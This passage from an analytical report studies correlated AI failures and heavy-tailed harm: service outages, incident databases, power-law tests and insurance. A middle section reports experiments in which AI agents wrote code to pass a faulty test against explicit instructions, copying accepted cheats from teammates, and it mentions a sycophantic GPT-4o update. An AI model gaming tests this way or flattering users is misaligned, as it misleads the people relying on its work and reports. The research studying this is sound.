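These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed, whereas ρ measures whether they fail on the same questions. Flawed questions could account for some of the agreement. For example, if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong.

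Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation comes closer to a shared failure. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and it ranked applicants consistently, 75% would get none. Using varied models therefore spared many applicants from rejection by every firm, but far fewer than independent choices would have.

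### Outages of AI services

Outages provide a longer record of shared failures than the three events. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had reported up to August 2024. Calculated from its totals, the mean outage lasted 74 minutes for ChatGPT, 101 for Claude and 105 for Character.AI. Two of Claude's 30 outages were major, meaning that they affected most users, compared with 28 of ChatGPT's 70.

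Most of an outage can pass before engineers find the cause. In a three-hour ChatGPT outage on April 10, 2024, they took 2 hours and 43 minutes to identify the problem and 10 minutes to apply a fix. Failures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's services followed strong weekly and monthly patterns, which a Poisson process with a constant rate would not produce.

Many serious faults at an AI provider affect only part of its service. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 96% affected only one endpoint, an address through which customers reach a model. Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April and more than about 49 hours in May.

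Testing whether durations are heavy-tailed requires data on extreme outliers, so an average or a 75th percentile is not enough. Ranganathan and colleagues focused on the 50th and 75th percentiles because they found these more useful for daily work than the outliers.

Users have reported more outages since then. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four major AI apps had a total of six days of severe disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them on Claude. A day counted as severe if users filed more than ten times the service's median number of daily complaints. Claude had almost no complaints in early 2025, so growth in its users may explain part of the increase.

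Separate models that share infrastructure can fail together. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that one network misconfiguration disrupted Claude Opus 4.5 and the company's Sonnet models for 78 minutes on December 14, 2025. *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time in September 2026. If each service were independently down 1% of the time, all four would be down together for about a third of a second a year. The entry gives no cause, but the services may have shared a supplier, or users leaving one failing service may have overloaded the others.

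### Contagion between agents

A common shock reaches every exposed unit directly, even if the units have no contact. In contagion, one unit's failure makes its neighbours more likely to fail, as would happen if failures passed from one service to the next through overload.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on contagion among AI agents, with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated this way. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

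In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to read. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence. Without it, agents with nothing to copy cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence acted as a common shock, and cheating then spread further through the cheats that were accepted.

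Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round but wasn't told whether the system had accepted it. Where honest agents gave no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

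The planted cheater can't explain all of this, because only six agents, about 2% of a network, could see its code at first. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, so seeing honest work fail probably started some of the cheating. Vaid's experiments that changed only what agents saw are better evidence of copying than the gap between 44% and 2%.

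A simple model shows how contagion differs from both ecological disturbances. Let x be the fraction of copies that have failed, and b the rate at which one failed copy would spread the failure if all the others were still working. Then

dx/dt = b × x × (1 − x)

If failures spread from copy to copy at a rate b of 1 per hour, starting with one failed copy in 10,000, then 1% have failed after 4.6 hours, half after 9.2 and 99% after 13.8. This looks like a catastrophe on a daily chart and a smooth curve on an hourly one. Each failure makes the remaining copies more likely to fail, whereas Lande's catastrophes and the steps of a diffusion don't depend on earlier ones, so the persistence exponents for catastrophes and steady noise don't apply here.

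Contagion dies out if each failed copy causes fewer than one further failure on average before someone corrects it. Operators can test for contagion by running groups of copies that are isolated from each other. If failures still coincide across groups, those failures have a common cause.

Labelling a cheat as wrong doesn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help, though Vaid didn't test that. Warnings from honest agents did help. After three rounds, the cheating rate in the networks was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

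A similar failure spread among 100 agents at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

### Staged release, varied models and withdrawal

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small share of users first. This limits the damage only if someone can recognize the fault at that stage. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, but they seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. Anthropic's routing error was like an accidental staged release. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days, and nobody identified it before the change in load balancing spread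 it.

Staging also can't reveal a weakness that appears only at full scale. Waymo says its confirmation requests had worked well in smaller power cuts. The company now has an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area for its cars, but the next overload could come from something other than traffic lights.

Varied models reduce the size of a shared failure, though with diminishing returns. Suppose an operator divides a large fleet equally among m models, with a correlation of ρ between copies of the same model and κ between copies of different ones. The variance of the failed fraction is then approximately

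p(1 − p) × (κ + (ρ − κ)/m)

In the earlier example with a ρ of 0.1, four unrelated models would halve the standard deviation, from 315 copies to 157. If κ is 0.05, four models lower it only to 249, and adding more models cannot bring it below 222.

Two of the Claude faults affected only TPU servers, which spared requests on other chips, but the differences between hardware platforms also made the faults harder to diagnose. Changing the company that hosts a model can protect against slow or failing servers, but it doesn't remove a flaw in the model's weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted models, found that under 0.3% of responses were slow at some hosts and nearly 5% at others. Automatic switching is difficult because some hosts report success even when a request has failed.

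A mixture of models might also slow contagion. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so an operator can't assume that one developer's models will always resist.

Fast withdrawal works best for software. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on Sunday night, once the problem had become clear, and restored the previous version over about 24 hours starting on Monday. Waymo could quickly stop taking passengers, but its cars were still on the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service.

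The strongest argument for a shared model is that one repair can reach every copy. Immunity can't spread quickly through a whole herd of animals in this way, but one new system prompt reduced sycophancy throughout ChatGPT. If an operator instead split the fleet equally among ten different models, and each developed faults as often as the shared model, there would be ten times as many faults to repair. Each fault would affect a tenth as many copies, so the average harm would be the same if repairs took equally long. Repairs might take longer, though, because a fault that affects fewer users produces fewer complaints.

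Varied models are therefore most useful when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same failures would separately, as when hundreds of cars need help from the same remote staff at once, or when the harm is irreversible. If operators can notice a fault quickly and undo it, a single model with a well-tested rollback procedure may be safer.

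## Severity in public records of AI incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo described their shared failures in detail, but three cases are too few to estimate how often AI does harm or how severe the worst harm is likely to be. Public databases now hold thousands of AI incidents. If harm is heavy-tailed, a few of these incidents should account for much of the total harm, and the worst incident so far may be a poor guide to how severe future ones could be.

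### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles they happen to have read. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Human editors group these submissions into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news automatically and sorts it with language models. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own.

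| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Events in which AI leads to certain harms, with potential harms listed separately as hazards | Incidents from the AI Incident Database |
| Who reports | Volunteers, checked by editors | News outlets, sorted by language models | Same as the AI Incident Database |
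| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,600 incidents |
| Severity | An older scale that rates near misses together with actual harm | Kind of harm, such as death or injury | Five levels for each of 13 kinds of harm |

Severity levels in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* run from negligible to catastrophic, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being rated. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explains that the model first summarizes an incident and lists its harms, then rates each harm from that list, without using the commentary in the original articles. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* states that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation.

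### One event or many

The number of incidents depends heavily on how a database groups its sources. The OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an accident and the lawsuit that follows months later can become two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but had only three individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles.

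In the AI Incident Database, the same search found 12 records for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two records, one based on OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Counting each record as one event would give the distribution of severity an extremely heavy tail, even though the harms took place in thousands of separate conversations.

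Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, automatically grouped 264,776 news reports of AI incidents. When they merged all reports connected by a chain of matches, one "incident" contained more than 260,000 of them. They then required every report in a group to match every other and got 54,386 incidents. On test data containing 351 known incidents, this stricter rule still produced 476.

The number of reports per incident looked heavy-tailed, with a fitted exponent of 2.53, but the power law doesn't hold far into the tail. About 1,900 incidents had more than 20 reports. If 2.53 is the exponent of the cumulative distribution, about 11 of these should have had more than 151 reports, and if it is the exponent of the density, the number should have been higher still. None had that many. The procedure may have imposed this limit, because it compared each report with the 150 most similar texts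 and the 150 most similar event descriptions. The number of reports also measures how much attention an incident attracted rather than how much harm it did.

Counts also depend on how people search for incidents. The AI Incident Database added 109 records between February and April 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that some came from targeted searches of news from Southeastern Europe, including one about a Croatian deepfake scam from 2023. On a chart of new records by month, the records from these searches would look like a rise in incidents.

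### Counts without a measure of use

Even a complete count of AI incidents would not give a rate without a measure of use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident counts depend on how dangerous a system is per use, how much people use it, and how likely they are to report what goes wrong. Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where a rate can be calculated, because companies must report both collisions and miles driven. Most AI companies publish no comparable figures.

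Mengesha and colleagues tried to fill this gap for chatbots with OpenAI's published figures. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. With rough allowances for error, they put the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen at about 59%.

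The records are more useful for showing which kinds of incident people report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. It also classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. When a scammer makes a convincing fake video, the AI system has usually worked as the scammer wanted. A tail fitted to the whole database would therefore mix harm from deliberate misuse with harm from system failures.

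### Testing for a power law

To test whether harm itself is heavy-tailed, we need to measure the harm from every incident in the same unit, such as dollars. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published the standard test for a power law in 2009. The first step is to choose a cutoff m, because real quantities usually follow a power law only above some size, if at all. For each possible cutoff, we fit a power law to the losses above it and measure the largest gap between the fitted and actual distributions. We keep the cutoff with the smallest gap.

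If n losses x₁, x₂, …, xₙ exceed the cutoff, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the exponent, which is the value that makes the observed losses most probable, is

α = n / (ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m))

With a cutoff of $1 million and losses of $2 million, $5 million and $30 million, the logarithms add up to 5.7 and α is 3/5.7, or 0.53. As before, α is the exponent of the tail probability, (m/x)^α. Clauset and colleagues use the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by 1.

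We can fit a power law to any set of positive numbers, so we then test how well it fits. We generate many artificial datasets from the fitted distribution and fit a power law to each in the same way. If fewer than 10% of them fit at least as badly as the real data, we reject the power law. Even if it passes, another distribution may describe the data better, so we also compare the likelihood of the data under the power law and under a lognormal.

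The mean loss is mα/(α − 1), so small differences in the exponent α matter most when it is near 1. With a cutoff m of $1 million, the mean is $3 million when α is 1.5, $11 million when it is 1.1 and $21 million when it is 1.05. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. The standard error of α is about α/√n, so an estimate of 1.1 from 100 losses has a 95% interval of roughly 0.88 to 1.32. The true mean could therefore be anywhere from about $4 million to infinite.

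The average of the recorded losses is also unreliable. If the true α is 1.1, 100 losses typically average about $5 million, less than half the true mean. But about one in twenty samples of that size contains a loss of roughly $1 billion or more, which alone adds about $10 million to the average. If the estimate of α stayed at 1.1, it would take about 465 losses above the cutoff to show that the mean is finite.

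The test also assumes that every loss comes from the same distribution. A record long enough to contain 465 large losses from AI agents might cover several generations of models used for different jobs.

### Ratings instead of amounts

The MIT data contains ratings rather than amounts. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed an export from June 2026, when the tracker rated ten kinds of harm. Each kind was rated separately for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, giving 30 ratings for each of 1,498 incidents, or 44,940 in all.

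The method builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is shared. The curve gives the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. The Gini index summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and close to 1 if one person earns nearly everything. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once, here the direct, indirect and inferred ratings.

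Giudici and colleagues measured how unequally the incidents are spread over the five severity levels. Their index is high when most incidents have the same rating, even if that rating is the lowest. A high Gini index would mean that a few incidents caused most of the harm if it were calculated from the harm of each incident, which we don't know.

Environmental harm ranked first, with an index of 0.4612. This is close to the value of about 0.4619 that would result if every direct, indirect and inferred rating were at the same level. Environmental harm ranked first because the incidents hardly ever involve any. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident in an older version of the tracker was rated above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

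Giudici and colleagues also ranked the ten kinds of harm by how far their direct ratings lean towards the severe end, with malicious content first and environmental harm last. One of their two main concentration indices gives exactly the reverse ranking. They caution that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, but still suggest that the categories with the highest index may deserve a closer look when setting priorities. The index alone is a weak reason for that, since it can be high when nearly all the ratings are low.

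The ratings alone cannot determine the tail exponent, α, because they rank incidents by severity without measuring how much their losses differ. If a tenth as many incidents reach each level as reach the one below, the same ratings fit different values of α, depending on the losses at each level. If each level starts at ten times the loss of the one below, α is 1. If it starts at twice the loss, α is 3.3 and the variance is finite. If it starts at 100 times the loss, α is 0.5 and even the mean is infinite.

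Attaching dollar amounts to the levels helps only a little. In a related survey of experts, MIT FutureTech used a scale on which "minor" financial losses run from $10,000 to $1 million, "substantial" ones to $100 million and "severe" ones to $10 billion, so a $2 million loss and a $90 million loss get the same rating. Cutoffs like these would let us roughly estimate an exponent for financial losses, but with so few levels we could hardly distinguish a power law from a lognormal.

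The tracker may also use lower cutoffs than the survey. In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, ten incidents had the top rating for direct financial loss, which on the survey's scale would mean at least $100 billion each. If the tracker uses the same cutoffs as the survey, some of those ratings are badly wrong.

### The insurance argument for thickening tails

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use, but that the worst ones are becoming more severe. They estimate that incidents involving the most advanced AI doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data is too noisy and covers too short a period for strong conclusions.

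Trout and colleagues draw their evidence on severity mainly from lawsuits. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false statements in its AI search results that had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and experiments in which AI systems gained capability faster than reliability.

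A rising maximum doesn't by itself show a thickening tail, because more incidents produce larger extremes even if the distribution stays the same. With a tail exponent α of 1, four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about four times as large. Making every loss ten times as large would also raise the maximum tenfold, but α would not change.

The increase from a refund to tens of millions is much more than fourfold, but the refund was not the worst AI incident up to 2022. In the MIT data, a 2018 incident involving airline passengers and crew has a rating of 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm. Trout and colleagues focus on systems built on language models, so older incidents don't refute their claim. Still, a few prominent lawsuits can't show how the tail of the severity distribution has changed, and some of the losses are only alleged or forecast.

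The argument about shared suppliers is stronger. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could lead thousands of customers to file claims at once, leaving an insurer with an enormous total even if no single customer lost much. The number of customers limits the size of this common shock, so it doesn't have a power-law tail, but it can still be ruinous.

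Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and some co-authors work for insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon. Concern about large losses creates demand for these companies' products, but a very heavy tail would make AI harder to insure, because one loss could exceed the premiums from all other customers. Other co-authors are researchers at universities and AI companies, who don't necessarily endorse every claim. The paper concludes only that losses could become heavy-tailed if the industry does little to control the largest risks.

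### Can thresholds create heavy tails?

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. In its model, a control parameter varies at random, and could represent a system's computing power, its autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state and does no damage until the parameter crosses a critical value, at which point the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. The chance of extreme damage therefore depends on the chance of crossing that value.

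Whether the damage has a power-law tail depends on what happens beyond the threshold. Suppose, for example, that damage is inversely proportional to the parameter's distance past the threshold, so it grows without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. Damage at least twice as large then requires the parameter to be within half the distance, which is about half as likely, so α is 1. This holds even if the parameter is Gaussian. But it requires that damage have no upper limit and that a system just past the threshold do more harm than one far beyond it.

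In the other version, damage grows with the distance past the threshold. The damage then has a power-law tail only if the parameter already has one. Perrier's main example is a fold, in which the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance. If damage is proportional to the jump, doubling the damage takes four times the distance. A parameter with a tail exponent of 1 would then produce damage with an exponent of 2, so the threshold makes the tail thinner. A Gaussian parameter would produce damage with a tail thinner than a Gaussian's.

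Perrier doesn't test the model on data or say what the parameter would be in a real system. The model does explain how a small change could cause a sudden failure, much as a modest rise in requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. But sudden failures don't imply a heavy tail, and the heavy tail here comes from the added assumptions.

### Losses in money

Some AI incidents have a dollar amount. Atherton lists a deepfake of Elton John that led an Ohio man to authorize $20,000 in charges, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a $25.6 million AI-assisted scam. We can't estimate an exponent from such cases without knowing how many scams of intermediate size went unreported.

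Cyber incidents are an obvious comparison because companies and insurers often record their cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses them to set a plausible range of losses for AI agents, from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems. It neither assumes that AI incidents follow the same frequencies nor estimates how often AI agents would cause claims. The comparison supports the possibility of very large losses, but an exponent fitted to cyber losses would apply to AI only if both had similar causes and limits on damage.

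We therefore still don't know whether AI harm has a power-law tail, a lognormal tail or a thinner one. In the MIT data, at most 332 of the 1,498 incidents had a direct financial rating above the lowest positive level. Even if we knew the amount of each of those losses, we would have fewer than the 465 needed to show that the mean is finite when α is 1.1.

Pooled insurance claims could eventually provide better data on severity. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers and American anaesthesiologists began collecting confidential malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong. The share of those claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s. Counting news articles could not have measured this change reliably. In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither mention AI nor charge for its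 risks, so insurers may already be paying for AI failures without recording them as such.
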